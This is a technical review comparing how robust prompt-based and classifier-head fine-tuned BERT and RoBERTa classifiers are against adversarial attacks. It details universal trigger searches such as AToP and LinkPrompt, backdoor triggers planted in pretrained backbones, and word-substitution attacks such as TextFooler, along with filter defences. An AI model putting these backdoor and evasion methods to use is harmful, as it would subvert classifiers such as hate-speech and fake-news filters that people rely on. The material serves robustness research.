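# Adversarial robustness of prompt-based fine-tuning compared with classifier-head fine-tuning

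## Two ways to build a classifier from a masked language model, and how attacks on it are scored

A masked language model is a neural network trained to fill in words missing from a text. Developers can turn it into a text classifier, such as a filter for fake reviews, in two ways. Classifier-head fine-tuning adds a new output layer (a head) to the model and trains the two together. Prompt-based fine-tuning rewords the task as a fill-in-the-blank question, which the model can answer with its existing parts, and trains the model on the task in that form. Adversarial robustness is the degree to which a classifier's answers stay correct when someone alters the text to fool it.

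Results differ on which method gives the more robust classifier. An attacker who probes only the public pretrained model can find phrases that break many prompt-based classifiers but barely affect classifiers with a head. Prompt-based classifiers are more robust when the attacker instead replaces words with near-synonyms. On AdvGLUE, a fixed set of adversarial test sentences, which type is more robust depends on the prompting method and on how robustness is scored.

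Most of the direct comparisons date from 2022 to 2024 and use models such as BERT and RoBERTa, which are small by current standards.

### Masked-word pretraining

Both methods start from the same backbone, the pretrained language model before it is adapted to a task. In *BERT*, Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2019) set the pattern for this pretraining. They split text from books and Wikipedia into tokens (words or pieces of words), picked 15% of the tokens at random, and trained a network to predict them from the words on both sides. They replaced most of the picked tokens with a special token, [MASK]. This training needs no human labelling because the correct answers are the original tokens.

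The network computes a vector for every input token, with 768 numbers in the smaller version of BERT and 1,024 in the larger. At a blank, an output matrix converts that vector into one score for each of the 30,000 vocabulary entries. A softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one, and training adjusts all the weights to make the missing token more probable.

Devlin and colleagues noted that this masking creates a mismatch between pretraining and later use, because [MASK] never appears in their classifiers' inputs. To reduce the mismatch, they replaced only 80% of the selected tokens with [MASK], replaced 10% with random tokens, and left 10% unchanged. A prompt-based classifier avoids this mismatch because every input contains a [MASK].

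Every input also begins with a token called [CLS], whose vector is meant to represent the whole sequence. BERT's pretraining used that vector to predict whether one passage followed another in the source text, but Devlin and colleagues warn that it is not a meaningful sentence representation until fine-tuning. Liu, Ott and colleagues (2019), in *RoBERTa*, retrained BERT's design on over 160GB of text instead of 16GB, with a vocabulary of about 50,000 entries. They dropped the passage-order task because results without it were as good or slightly better. RoBERTa is therefore pretrained only to fill in blanks, and no pretraining task takes its prediction from the [CLS] position.

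### One film review, two classifiers

Suppose the task is to label film reviews as positive or negative, and the review is "No reason to watch it." Gao, Fisch and Chen (2020) use this example to explain prompt-based fine-tuning in *Making Pre-trained Language Models Better Few-shot Learners*, and it can also illustrate classifier-head fine-tuning.

With a head, the backbone receives the review with [CLS] in front and computes its vectors. The classifier discards all of them except the one at [CLS] and passes that one to the head, which returns a score for "positive" and a score for "negative". In the notation of Malladi, Wettig and colleagues (2023), in *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, the output is

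f(s) = Γ(h_CLS(s))

where s is the input text, h_CLS(s) is the backbone's vector at [CLS], and Γ is the head. Nothing in the pretrained model corresponds to Γ. Its weights normally start from random values (random parameters, for short), so before training the two scores are arbitrary. Training compares the scores with the correct label and adjusts the head and the whole backbone at once. The early corrections to the backbone therefore pass through weights that still mean nothing, and some researchers suspect that this does damage.

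The number of random parameters depends on the backbone. In the simplest design, Γ is a single matrix with one row per class. For two classes and the 1,024-number vectors of RoBERTa-large, Gao and colleagues count 2,048 new parameters. The standard RoBERTa head in Hugging Face's code library is bigger because it sends the [CLS] vector through an extra dense layer (768 × 768 in the base-size model) and a tanh function before the final matrix. According to a reply in the forum thread *What is the purpose of the additional dense layer in classification heads?*, the library's developers added this layer mostly to make the RoBERTa classifier match BERT's. BERT already has such a layer from its passage-order task, but RoBERTa has neither the task nor the layer.

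A two-class BERT-base classifier gets 768 × 2 = 1,536 new weights, while a RoBERTa-base classifier gets those and another 589,824, or about 385 times as many in total. "Fine-tuning with a head" is therefore a rather different experimental treatment on the two backbones. The head also does not always start from random values. Malladi and colleagues first train Γ alone with the backbone frozen, then begin full fine-tuning from the trained Γ.

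With a prompt, the developer first adds a template, a fixed piece of text that contains a blank. Gao and colleagues use "It was [MASK].", so the backbone receives "No reason to watch it. It was [MASK]." The developer also picks a label word for each class, here "great" for positive and "terrible" for negative. (Other authors call the label words candidate answers, or call the mapping from classes to words a verbalizer.) The classifier then takes the vector at the blank and checks which of the two words scores higher there:

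f(s) = Φ_labelsᵀ h_MASK(s)

Here s includes the template, and h_MASK(s) is the vector at the blank. Φ is the output matrix from pretraining, with one column for each vocabulary entry, and Φ_labels keeps only the columns for "great" and "terrible". The score for "positive" is the dot product of the "great" column with the vector at the blank. A softmax over the two scores turns them into class probabilities:

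p(positive) = exp(w_great · h_MASK) / [exp(w_great · h_MASK) + exp(w_terrible · h_MASK)]

where w_great and w_terrible are the two columns. Every number in this calculation exists before fine-tuning begins. A backbone that has absorbed a lot of English will probably prefer "terrible" after "No reason to watch it" before it has met a single labelled review, and training then sharpens a preference that was already there.

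In the Hugging Face code, RoBERTa's masked-word output also has a 768 × 768 dense layer between the backbone and the vocabulary matrix. The formula does not show this layer because h_MASK is its output. Both kinds of RoBERTa classifier therefore pass their chosen vector through a dense layer of the same size, but its weights come from pretraining in the prompt-based classifier and start out random in the classifier-head one.

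Templates vary widely. For tasks that compare two sentences, Gao and colleagues put the blank between them, as in "first sentence? [MASK], second sentence", with "Yes", "Maybe" and "No" as label words. A null template adds only the blank to the input. Some classifiers average the scores from several templates, and few-shot methods such as LM-BFF, PET and iPET refine the basic method further.

### What fine-tuning changes

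Both methods update every weight in the backbone, although "prompting" more often refers to techniques that leave the model unchanged. In in-context learning, which GPT-3 made famous, the user writes a few solved examples into the input and the weights stay fixed. Soft prompts are a middle case, in which the developer trains extra vectors that go in alongside the input but freezes the backbone. When the backbone is frozen, an attacker who has downloaded the public version has an exact copy of most of the system. With prompt-based fine-tuning, the attacker has only the weights that training started from, and how far the finished classifier has moved from them has to be measured. Findings about frozen models therefore may not apply to fine-tuned ones.

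Prompt-based fine-tuning became popular as a few-shot technique, used when each class has only a few labelled examples (usually 16 to 64 in this literature). Gao and colleagues argued that a couple of thousand new parameters are hard to learn from 32 reviews, and that prompting avoids adding them. This argument is much weaker when there are thousands of labelled examples. Raman, Maini and colleagues (2023) report in *Model-tuning Via Prompts Makes NLP Models Adversarially Robust* that nobody before them had fine-tuned a full model through prompts on complete training sets. They suggest this was because the gain in ordinary accuracy is negligible and nobody had looked at robustness.

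### What the attacker can reach

An attack experiment has to fix what the attacker knows, and the studies in this area make three different assumptions.

Xu, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring the Universal Vulnerability of Prompt-based Learning Paradigm*, give the attacker very little: the public backbone and a pile of ordinary text. The attacker has never seen the finished classifier or its training data, and does not even know what task it performs. What remains possible is to search for a universal trigger, a short token sequence that causes errors on many different inputs when someone inserts it into them. Xu and colleagues look for sequences that make the backbone bad at filling blanks in general, in the hope that classifiers built on it will inherit the weakness. (They also study an attacker who tampers with the backbone before its release. That is a separate threat, since it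 requires control over pretraining.)

The two formulas suggest that this attacker starts with an advantage against prompt-based classifiers. The public download includes the output matrix Φ and everything else needed to compute a score for "great" at the blank. The head Γ doesn't exist until the developer trains it, so the attacker can test attacks in advance only against the [CLS] vector.

Raman and colleagues assume much more access. Their attacker can send text to the finished classifier as often as the attack requires and watch how the output changes. Word-substitution attacks rely on this access. TextFooler, a common one, first identifies the words that matter most to the prediction, then replaces them with near-synonyms. On the film review, it might find that "reason" matters most and try "motive", then move on to "watch". The attack succeeds if the prediction flips before the permitted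 substitutions run out. Xu and colleagues note that attacks of this type often need hundreds of queries for a single adversarial example. Because the search runs separately on each classifier, two classifiers in the same experiment are tested on different altered sentences, each set fitted to its target.

The remaining option is to reuse examples made against other models. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial GLUE*, built the AdvGLUE test set for this purpose from GLUE, a standard collection of English language-understanding tasks. For the word-level attacks, they generated altered sentences against one of three stand-in classifiers (a BERT, a RoBERTa and an ensemble of RoBERTas) and kept only those that also fooled the other two. Human annotators then removed sentences whose meaning had changed or become unclear. The test set is fixed, so anyone can run a new classifier on it.

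Testing on a fixed file takes little compute, and classifiers are easy to compare because they all face the same sentences. But it is a weaker test than a live attack, because nobody has searched for the new classifier's own mistakes. The file also favors some models over others, because its automatically generated word-level sentences were included for fooling BERT and RoBERTa classifiers. A classifier whose errors differ from theirs will look robust on these sentences even if a direct attack would break it.

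A classifier can do badly against one of these attackers and well against another, which may explain part of the disagreement in the literature. The scoring also makes that disagreement harder to interpret.

### Four measures of robustness

Clean accuracy is accuracy on unaltered inputs. Robust accuracy is the share of all test inputs that the classifier still gets right under attack, so inputs it got wrong before the attack count as failures. Raman and colleagues report robust accuracy on 1,000 test inputs per dataset.

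Xu and colleagues report the attack success rate, which is the share of originally correct predictions that the attack turns wrong. The attacker has a small set of triggers, and an attack counts as successful if any of them flips the prediction, so adding triggers can raise the rate but not lower it.

In *Adversarial Robustness of Prompt-based Few-Shot Learning for Natural Language Understanding*, Nookala, Mukherjee and colleagues (2023) prefer the relative drop, which is the fall from clean to adversarial accuracy divided by clean accuracy. They want to know how far accuracy under attack would fall short of the expectations of someone who relied on the clean score alone.

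In a live attack on the same test inputs, the attack success rate equals the relative drop. If a classifier gets C inputs right before the attack and S of those right after it, both are (C − S)/C. The two measures differ on a fixed set like AdvGLUE, where the clean score comes from one collection of sentences and the adversarial score from another, which its makers selected for difficulty. The drop therefore combines the effect of the alterations with the effect of the selection.

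Robust accuracy and attack success rate can rank two classifiers differently. The invented numbers below are for two classifiers facing the same attack on 1,000 inputs.

| | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Attack success rate (= relative drop) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier A | 90% (900 right) | 63% (630 right) | 30% (270 of 900 lost) |
| Classifier B | 75% (750 right) | 60% (600 right) | 20% (150 of 750 lost) |

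A has higher robust accuracy, with 30 more correct answers than B under attack. B has a lower attack success rate, since it loses a fifth of its correct answers while A loses nearly a third. A is the better choice for deployment in a hostile setting, but B's clean score is a more reliable guide to its accuracy under attack.

The relative measures can also make a poor classifier look robust. A classifier that answers "positive" to everything is useless, but it scores 50% on a balanced test set and has an attack success rate of zero, because no attack can change its output. The problem is harder to spot in less extreme cases, where a poorly trained classifier may look robust simply because it had few correct answers to lose. A low attack success rate is therefore hard to interpret without the clean accuracy.

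The choice of measure matters more when training data is scarce. When two classifiers have the same clean accuracy, all of these measures rank them the same way in a live attack. With complete training sets, clean accuracies are nearly equal. On SST-2, a standard set of film-review sentences, Raman and colleagues report 93.6% with a head and 93.9% with prompts. With only 16 examples per class, Gao and colleagues got 81.4% with a head and 92.7% with a prompt on the same task. With a gap that large, which method ranks higher can depend on the measure.

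## Attacks searched on the pretrained model alone

Xu and colleagues searched for universal triggers on the public backbone, a method they named AToP ("Adversarial Triggers on Prompt-based Learning"). One trigger they found in RoBERTa-large is "Videos Loading Replay". Putting it in front of a false news story about Barack Obama resigning changed a prompt-based detector's output from "fake" to "real". The same phrase changed a prompt-based hate-speech detector's output on an abusive tweet from "hate" to "harmless".

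### How the search works

Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019) introduced the search method in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP* and ran it on finished classifiers. They chose a wrong answer, put a trigger in front of a batch of inputs, and changed the trigger one token at a time to make that answer more probable across the batch. A three-word trigger found this way cut a sentiment classifier's accuracy on positive reviews from 86.2% to 29.1%. The search needs the classifier's gradients, so the attacker must have a full copy of it.

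Xu and colleagues ran the search on the backbone instead. For each trigger they took 512 examples from Wikitext, a collection of Wikipedia articles, and hid one word in each. They then looked for the trigger t that minimizes

L(t) = (1/|D′|) Σ log F(x′, t)_y

where D′ is the set of masked texts, x′ is one of them, y is its hidden word, and F(x′, t)_y is the probability that the backbone assigns to y once t is in the text. Suppose the text is "The castle stands on a hill above the river" and the last word is hidden. The backbone probably rates "river" as fairly likely. A successful trigger, inserted a few words before the blank, makes that probability collapse, and it has the same effect on most other texts.

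An attacker can change the pixels of an image by tiny amounts, but a text attack has to swap one whole token for another. Trying every vocabulary entry at every position would take too long, so the search estimates the effect of each swap from the gradient:

t_i ← argmin over t′ of (e_t′ − e_t_i)ᵀ ∇L(t)

Here e_t_i is the input vector of the current token at position i, e_t′ is the vector of a possible replacement, and ∇L(t) is the gradient of L with respect to e_t_i. Each estimate takes one dot product. The estimates assume that L changes linearly between one token and another, which is only roughly true, so the search runs the backbone on the five most promising replacements to measure the real change in L. As a beam search, it keeps the five best versions of the trigger found so far and moves on to the next position.

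The formula for L contains no label words, but a prompt-based sentiment classifier compares only two of them, such as "good" and "bad". A trigger could therefore ruin the backbone's prediction in the river example without changing which label word scores higher. Only an experiment could show whether the classifiers inherit the backbone's weakness.

They did build some knowledge of prompts into the search. Templates usually stand at the beginning or end of an input, so they hid words only in the first or last tenth of each text and placed the trigger within a few words of the blank. They mixed the two positions when searching for one group of trigger sets and searched each position separately for the other. To use a trigger from the second group, an attacker has to know whether the developer put the blank before or after the text.

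Many of the resulting triggers look like stray text from web pages, such as button labels, video captions and scraps of code. Xu and colleagues think that developers did not remove this material from the pretraining text and that the backbone learned spurious associations from it. This is plausible, but they inferred it from reading the triggers and did not test it.

### Success against prompt-based classifiers

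Xu and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa-large on six tasks: detecting fake reviews, fake news and hate speech, classifying the sentiment of film reviews from IMDB and from SST-2, and sorting AG news stories into four topics. They used 64 examples per class for fake reviews and fake news, which they considered harder, and 16 for the other tasks. Each task had four templates: a null template and a hand-written one, each with the blank either before or after the text. They always placed the trigger between the text and the template.

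The best trigger set, with five tokens per trigger and separate searches for the two positions, had an average attack success rate of 49.9%. Five random words averaged about 18%. The five-token triggers that do not depend on the position of the blank averaged 48.4%, so an attacker who doesn't know the position loses little. Shorter triggers were weaker. The better three-token set averaged 36%, compared with 12% for three random words.

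These rates count an attack as successful if any of three triggers flips the prediction. The triggers probably don't work independently, but if they did, each would need to succeed only about 21% of the time to give a combined rate of 50%. A trigger that forces every input into one class flips only inputs from the other classes, which are half the inputs in a balanced two-class task. Three triggers that forced the same class would do no better than one, while two that forced opposite classes would flip every input. The rates for random strings also allow three tries, so the comparison with them is fair. But an attacker who can post only one version of a text should expect a success rate below 49.9%.

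Success rates also vary widely between templates. On AG news the mean is 43.9%, with a spread of ±38.3 points across the four templates. Much of this spread comes from the difference between null and hand-written templates, which Xu and colleagues report separately. Averaged over the six tasks and both five-token sets, the attack succeeded about 65% of the time against null templates and 33% against hand-written ones. The two figures are 60.5% and 7.6% on AG news, and 70.1% and 15.2% on fake reviews. Fake news is the exception, with 65.4% and 60.9%. Whether the blank came before or after the text made little difference on average.

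The hand-written templates were very short, such as "It was [MASK]." or "[MASK] news" in square brackets. Even a few fixed words seem to help, perhaps because they give the backbone some evidence about the masked word that the trigger does not alter. On AG news and fake reviews, the success rate against hand-written templates is close to the rate for random strings over all templates (5.6% and 17.7%), so the searched phrases may work no better than noise against hand-written templates on these tasks. Developers who use null templates have much more reason to worry about AToP than those who include even a few words in the template.

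Xu and colleagues varied the number of training examples per class from 8 to 128 and found that the attack succeeded less often as the number grew. They did not test more than 128, so the experiment does not show how much of the weakness remains in a prompt-based classifier trained on tens of thousands of examples.

The triggers that Xu and colleagues found on RoBERTa-large also worked, without a new search, on prompt-based classifiers built from BERT-large. The best set averaged about 41%, and the advantage of five-token triggers over three-token ones nearly disappeared. They report no results for random strings on BERT-large, so it is unclear how much of the 41% is due to the search. If random words affected BERT-large as much as they did RoBERTa-large, the search would account for a bit more than half of it.

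### The same attacker against classifiers with a head

A head takes its input from the [CLS] position, where the backbone has no hidden word to predict. Xu and colleagues therefore needed a different objective, and they tried two. The first lowers the probability that the backbone, at the [CLS] position, predicts the [CLS] token itself. The second looks for the trigger that moves the [CLS] vector as far as possible:

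maximize Σ ‖h_CLS(x) − h_CLS(x, t)‖

where h_CLS(x) is the vector for the unaltered text and h_CLS(x, t) is the vector once the trigger is in it. They called this version of the attack AToFT and reported results for the second objective. The table compares the five-token results with those of the best AToP set. All figures are percentages, and the prompt columns are averages over the four templates.

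| Task | Prompt: clean accuracy | Prompt: random strings | Prompt: AToP | Head: clean accuracy | Head: random strings | Head: AToFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake reviews | 85.9 | 17.7 | 36.0 | 85.5 | 11.0 | 14.6 |
| Fake news | 76.8 | 12.8 | 61.8 | 86.2 | 2.6 | 2.9 |
| Hate speech | 81.8 | 29.2 | 51.1 | 81.5 | 6.4 | 10.0 |
| IMDB | 85.7 | 8.1 | 43.7 | 80.0 | 8.1 | 10.5 |
| SST-2 | 85.5 | 33.0 | 62.6 | 78.1 | 10.8 | 12.0 |
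| AG news | 87.1 | 5.6 | 43.9 | 86.1 | 3.0 | 5.8 |
| Average | 83.8 | 17.7 | 49.9 | 82.9 | 7.0 | 9.3 |

The searched triggers beat random strings by about two percentage points against classifier heads, but the three-token triggers did slightly worse than random (4.0% versus 4.8%). Average clean accuracy is almost the same for prompt-based and head-based classifiers, so the heads' apparent robustness is not merely a result of having fewer correct answers to lose.

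The comparison would be unfair if the heads had been trained on much more data, since more data also protects prompt-based classifiers. Xu and colleagues do not state how many examples they used for the heads in the AToFT experiment, but the heads were probably few-shot. Their RoBERTa-large head scores 78.1% on SST-2, close to the 81.4% of Gao and colleagues' few-shot head. *Red Alarm for Pre-trained Models* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2021) reports 95.4% for a head trained on the full SST-2 dataset, even with the smaller RoBERTa-base.

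In the columns for random strings, random words flip 17.7% of correct predictions in prompt-based classifiers and 7.0% in classifiers with a head. Prompt-based classifiers are therefore more easily disrupted by meaningless insertions, even without a search on the backbone. Part of the gap between 49.9% and 9.3% may come from this general fragility rather than from weaknesses that the search found in the backbone.

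Xu and colleagues tried two searches for triggers on the pretrained model, and both failed against classifiers with a head. This does not establish their broader conclusion that such classifiers are not vulnerable to triggers constructed from the pretrained model. AToFT selects triggers by how far they shift the [CLS] vector, but the classifier's prediction also depends on the direction of the shift. With the simplest two-class head, the prediction changes only if the vector moves far enough along one line in a space of 1,024 dimensions, and the attacker cannot know which line because the developer has not yet trained the head. A trigger could therefore move the vector a long way in other directions without changing any predictions.

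They also do not report what happens when someone inserts the AToP triggers themselves, such as "Videos Loading Replay", into inputs for a classifier with a head. Those phrases disturb the backbone's processing of the whole text, and some of that disturbance could reach [CLS]. Without this test, the experiment changes both the attack and the classifier at once.

Zhang and colleagues provide some independent evidence that classifier heads resist this attacker. As a baseline for a different attack, they used the earlier Softmax Attack, which searches a clean backbone for inputs that might control the output of whatever head a developer adds later. They tried it on BERT and RoBERTa-base classifiers trained on full datasets. Under this attack, RoBERTa-base misclassified between 4% and 8% of SST-2 sentences and under 2% of emails in a spam-detection task. On a toxicity task the figure reached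 30% in one direction, but their measure also counts inputs that the classifier gets wrong without any trigger, and such mistakes are common on that task. They attribute the method's weakness on text to the vocabulary's limited choice of tokens.

The same baseline worked better on images, where the attacker can adjust pixels continuously. It succeeded 92% of the time for one class on one of the image classifiers. *Downstream-agnostic Adversarial Examples* (2023) reports that image perturbations computed on a pretrained encoder alone remained highly effective after full fine-tuning of the encoder. So such attacks can succeed even when the encoder is fully fine-tuned and the attacker doesn't know the final classifier. AToFT may have failed against text classifiers with a head because searching over tokens is difficult. If so, a better search could succeed.

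An attacker who has a copy of a fine-tuned text classifier can find universal triggers for it. In *Why do universal adversarial attacks work on large language models?*, Subhash, Bialas and colleagues (2023) searched for triggers against a sentiment classifier built from DistilBERT, a compact version of BERT. A five-token trigger cut its accuracy on positive reviews from 89.2% to 2.4%, and a ten-token trigger cut it to 0.4%. The classifier presumably had a classification head, the usual design for DistilBERT.

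An attacker without a copy of the fine-tuned model may still guess the task and train a substitute. Wallace and colleagues searched for single-word triggers on two classifiers that judge whether one sentence follows from another, then tested the triggers on a third. Its accuracy on pairs where the second sentence did follow fell from 90.9% to below 1% on average. These were older networks, not fine-tuned masked language models, and Wallace and colleagues traced the triggers to biases in the classifiers' shared training data. Still, the result suggests that a classifier head's protection against AToP's attacker depends partly on the attacker not knowing the task.

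### What happens to the vectors

Xu and colleagues also plotted the vectors that each kind of classifier uses for prediction. For the prompt-based classifiers, they reduced the [MASK] vectors to two dimensions and compared inputs with and without a trigger. On most tasks, the trigger moved the vectors clearly away from their original positions. For the classifiers with a head, they plotted the [CLS] vectors before and after fine-tuning, with and without a trigger. The trigger hardly moved these vectors, but fine-tuning moved them a great deal.

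From this they argue that fine-tuning with a head shifts the [CLS] vector so far that triggers found on the original backbone stop working. The plots are also consistent with a simpler explanation, that the trigger barely moved the [CLS] vector even in the original backbone. In that case, the search had failed before fine-tuning began. The large shift from fine-tuning also sets the scale of the plot, which makes smaller shifts from the trigger hard to see.

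The [MASK] plots show the classifiers only after fine-tuning, so they cannot establish that prompt-based fine-tuning changes the backbone's vectors less than classifier-head fine-tuning does. That claim is central to the usual explanation for why triggers found on the pretrained model still work after fine-tuning.

### More fluent triggers, and a filter against them

AToP's phrases stand out in a film review or a news story, so a defender can try to remove them. Xu and colleagues built a filter that uses the language model GPT-2-large to measure a text's perplexity, or how improbable the text is under the model. The filter deletes each word in turn, and if the perplexity falls, the word was probably out of place and the filter leaves it out.

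This filter reduced the success rate of the best AToP set from 51.1% to 17.9% on hate speech and from 62.6% to 14.4% on SST-2. Both reduced rates are below those of random strings without a filter. The filter also lowered clean accuracy by 5 points on hate speech and 2.5 on SST-2, because it deletes some legitimate words.

Xu and Wang (2024), in *LinkPrompt*, tried to make the triggers harder to detect. (This is a different Xu.) They added a second term to the objective:

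L(t) = L_adv(t) + α L_sem(t)

L_adv is AToP's objective in slightly different notation. L_sem is lower when each trigger token is likely given the tokens before it, and α sets the weight of L_sem. With α = 0, the method is the same as AToP. Xu and Wang do not try to make the trigger fit the surrounding text, which is impossible for a phrase that has to work in any text.

They attacked prompt-based classifiers built from RoBERTa-large on the same six tasks, with the same numbers of training examples. On every task, some value of α gave a higher success rate than AToP. The best rates were above 70% on all six tasks and close to 100% on AG news, SST-2 and IMDB. However, the best α differs from task to task, and an attacker who doesn't know the task can't choose it, so the best rates overstate what this attacker could achieve.

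On BERT-large, with five-token triggers found on RoBERTa-large, LinkPrompt averages 48% to 50% over the six tasks, depending on the fixed value of α, and AToP averages 45%. With seven tokens, LinkPrompt averages 52% to 58% and AToP 49%. With three tokens, AToP is clearly better, at 61% against 38% to 44% for LinkPrompt. The fluency requirement seems to weaken the attack too much when the trigger has only three tokens.

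The 61% is surprisingly high, because Xu and colleagues got only 30% to 39% with three-token AToP triggers on the same two backbones, even though they counted an attack as successful if any of three triggers worked. Xu and Wang define success for a single trigger. The templates also differed somewhat, since Xu and Wang always put the blank after the text, but a gap this large suggests that the success rate depends heavily on which phrases a given search happens to find.

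Xu and Wang asked ChatGPT whether a text with a LinkPrompt trigger or one with an AToP trigger was more natural. It chose the LinkPrompt text in 52% to 93% of cases, depending on the task and the trigger length. The triggers still read like headlines or menu items unrelated to the surrounding text, and Xu and Wang acknowledge that human evaluations found they lacked naturalness.

They also tested a perplexity filter that removes a word only if deleting it changes the perplexity by at least a set amount. It performed much worse than the original version. Clean accuracy dropped by about 10 points on SST-2 and 16 on hate speech. Five-token AToP triggers still succeeded 42% of the time on SST-2 after filtering, compared with 14% in the earlier experiment. LinkPrompt triggers succeeded 55% of the time, and some weaker ones became more effective. Given the loss of clean accuracy, the filter was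 probably deleting words that the classifiers needed.

The same defence removed most of the threat with little drawback in the first experiment but was barely worth using in the second, even against AToP's own triggers. The details of the filter evidently matter, and neither group tested an attacker who optimizes triggers specifically to get past it.

Xu and Wang did not test classifiers with a head, so LinkPrompt strengthens the evidence that prompt-based classifiers are vulnerable without improving the comparison. (They did find that the triggers affect the generative models Llama 2 and GPT-3.5.)

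### Backdoors planted in the backbone

A more powerful attacker alters the pretrained model before developers download it. The attacker trains the model to react to a chosen rare token, called a backdoor trigger, and to behave normally otherwise. Developers then fine-tune the model without knowing about the trigger.

Xu and colleagues call their version BToP. They took RoBERTa-large and continued its pretraining on 30,000 sentences from Wikitext. Alongside the ordinary masked-word loss they used a second loss, which is the average distance

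‖h_MASK(x′, t) − v_t‖

between the backbone's output vector at the blank when trigger t is present and a fixed vector v_t that they had chosen in advance. After this training, the trigger produces nearly the same vector whatever the rest of the text contains.

The attacker does not know the later task and so cannot link a trigger to a class. Xu and colleagues therefore planted six triggers whose vectors form three opposite pairs. In the simplest two-class classifier, the answer depends on the sign of (w₁ − w₂) · h, where w₁ and w₂ are the weights for the two classes and h is the vector at the blank. Replacing h with −h reverses the sign, so the two triggers in each pair should produce opposite answers. Extra layers and bias terms can break this symmetry, but with six triggers the attack can still work if some of them fail.

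BToP succeeded 99.5% of the time on average and at least 98% of the time on every task. Clean accuracy stayed within about 3.5 points of the accuracy with a clean backbone, and on SST-2 it was higher. Training on up to 128 examples per class did not noticeably weaken the backdoor, though it did weaken AToP's triggers. In the plots, BToP also shifts the [MASK] vectors more than AToP does.

The technique came from an attack on classifiers with a head, so this result does not show that prompts are a special weakness. Zhang and colleagues had already planted six triggers in BERT and RoBERTa-base, tying each one to a fixed output vector in the same way. They then added heads and fine-tuned on full sentiment, toxicity and spam datasets of 12,000 to 67,000 training examples. The best trigger for each class had a success rate of 97% to 100% on RoBERTa-base and 92% to 100% on BERT. Clean accuracy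 on SST-2 was 95.5% with the altered RoBERTa-base and 95.4% with the original.

A classifier head gives little protection here because the attacker does not have to predict its weights. If a trigger always produces the same vector, each head will assign the same class to every input containing the trigger. The head's random initialization affects only which class that is, and Zhang and colleagues found that a trigger's class changed with the random seed.

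Fine-tuning can still damage a planted backdoor. Zhang and colleagues found that higher learning rates weakened it, and that triggers were much less reliable if they appeared in the fine-tuning data. Removing neurons that were inactive on clean inputs, then fine-tuning again, cut the success rates on SST-2 from 100% and 93% for the two classes to 9% and 13%, and lowered accuracy by about one point. They also tried resetting BERT's dense layer after [CLS] to random weights before fine-tuning, which cut the SST-2 rates to 58% and 7% with no loss of accuracy. A randomly initialized layer between the backbone and the output can therefore disrupt even a planted trigger, although in this experiment the effect was much stronger for one class than the other.

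Later papers differ on how well these backdoors survive fine-tuning. *BadPre* (2021) reports that its own backdoor for pretrained language models persists after a head is added and the model is fine-tuned, though longer fine-tuning generally weakened the attack. *Model Supply Chain Poisoning* (2024) concludes that existing methods either lose much of their success after fine-tuning or do not work across all tasks. Planting such a backdoor takes little compute. *LMSanitator* (2023) reports poisoning RoBERTa-large in under 70 minutes on a single consumer graphics card.

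Developers can reduce the risk of planted backdoors by downloading backbones only from trusted publishers, and Zhang and colleagues recommend digital signatures for this purpose. Neither precaution helps against AToP, because its triggers are found by searching the genuine model.

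## Word-substitution attacks on the finished classifier

In AToP, the attacker chooses a trigger before the classifier exists. When the attacker can query the finished classifier instead, the ranking reverses, and prompt-based classifiers do better than classifiers with a head. Most of the evidence comes from experiments by Raman and colleagues, who used four attacks: TextFooler, TextBugger, BERT-Attack and adversarial misspellings.

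### How the attacks choose their changes

Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, designed TextFooler for an attacker who sees only the class probabilities that the classifier returns. It begins by ranking the words of the text. For each word w in a text X, it deletes the word and computes

I(w) = F_y(X) − F_y(X without w)

where F_y is the probability of the correct class y. (If the deletion alone changes the predicted class, TextFooler adds the rise in the new class's probability.) Suppose a classifier gives "negative" a probability of 0.95 on "No reason to watch it", and 0.70 once "reason" is gone. The importance of "reason" is then 0.25. Function words such as "the" and "when" drop off the list, because replacing them tends to ruin the grammar.

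TextFooler then works down the list, starting with the most important word. It collects up to 50 near neighbours of that word from a set of word vectors built to place synonyms close together and antonyms far apart, and keeps only those with the same part of speech. It substitutes each remaining candidate into the text, compares the result with the original using a separate network that turns sentences into vectors, and discards the candidate if the two vectors differ too much. It then runs the classifier on the text with each remaining candidate. If any of them changes the prediction, TextFooler picks the one that stays closest to the original text and stops. Otherwise it keeps the candidate that most lowers the probability of the correct class and moves on to the next word.

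In one of Jin and colleagues' examples, replacing "contrived situations" with "engineered circumstances" and "totally" with "fully" changed a film-review classifier's answer from negative to positive. Their attack cut the accuracy of BERT with a classifier head on short film reviews from 86.0% to 11.5% by changing about 17% of the words. When they chose the words to replace at random, accuracy fell only to 68.3%. Much of the attack's strength therefore comes from how it ranks the words to replace.

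The other three attacks also look for influential words but change them differently. *TextBugger* (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2018) combines one word-level edit with four character-level ones: inserting a space, deleting a letter, swapping two letters, and replacing a letter with a lookalike or one next to it on the keyboard. The attack tries all five edits on each word and keeps the most damaging. Raman and colleagues used only the word-level edit, which chooses from five neighbouring words. Their "TextBugger" is therefore close to TextFooler with far fewer candidate words, and it does less damage.

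*BERT-ATTACK* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2020) finds substitutes by running the original BERT, a masked language model, over the text and collecting the words with the highest predicted probability at each position. It leaves the original word visible, because if "cat" were hidden in "I like the cat", BERT could just as well predict "dog". The substitutes usually fit the sentence but are not always synonyms. For sentiment tasks, the attack also filters out antonyms, which BERT does not reliably distinguish from synonyms.

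The misspelling attack comes from *Combating Adversarial Misspellings with Robust Word Recognition* (Pruthi, Dhingra and Lipton, 2019). It swaps, drops, adds or mistypes letters inside a word but keeps the first and last letters, because people can usually still read such words. One edit per sentence cut a BERT sentiment classifier's accuracy from 90.3% to 45.8%.

Texts altered to fool one classifier often fail to fool another. Jin and colleagues tested two older kinds of network on altered IMDB reviews that had fooled BERT, and the networks still classified about 85% of them correctly.

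### Prompts and heads trained on full datasets

Raman and colleagues' prompt-based method is called MVP ("Model-tuning Via Prompts"). They fine-tuned RoBERTa-base on the full training sets of five tasks: SST-2, AG News, BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about a passage), DBPedia (sorting texts into 14 topics) and MRPC (judging whether two sentences are paraphrases). MVP puts each input into four templates, scores the label words at each blank and averages the scores. For SST-2, the templates were "Sentiment of the statement is [MASK].", "This is a [MASK] statement", "The statement is [MASK]" and a null template, and the label words were "positive" and "negative".

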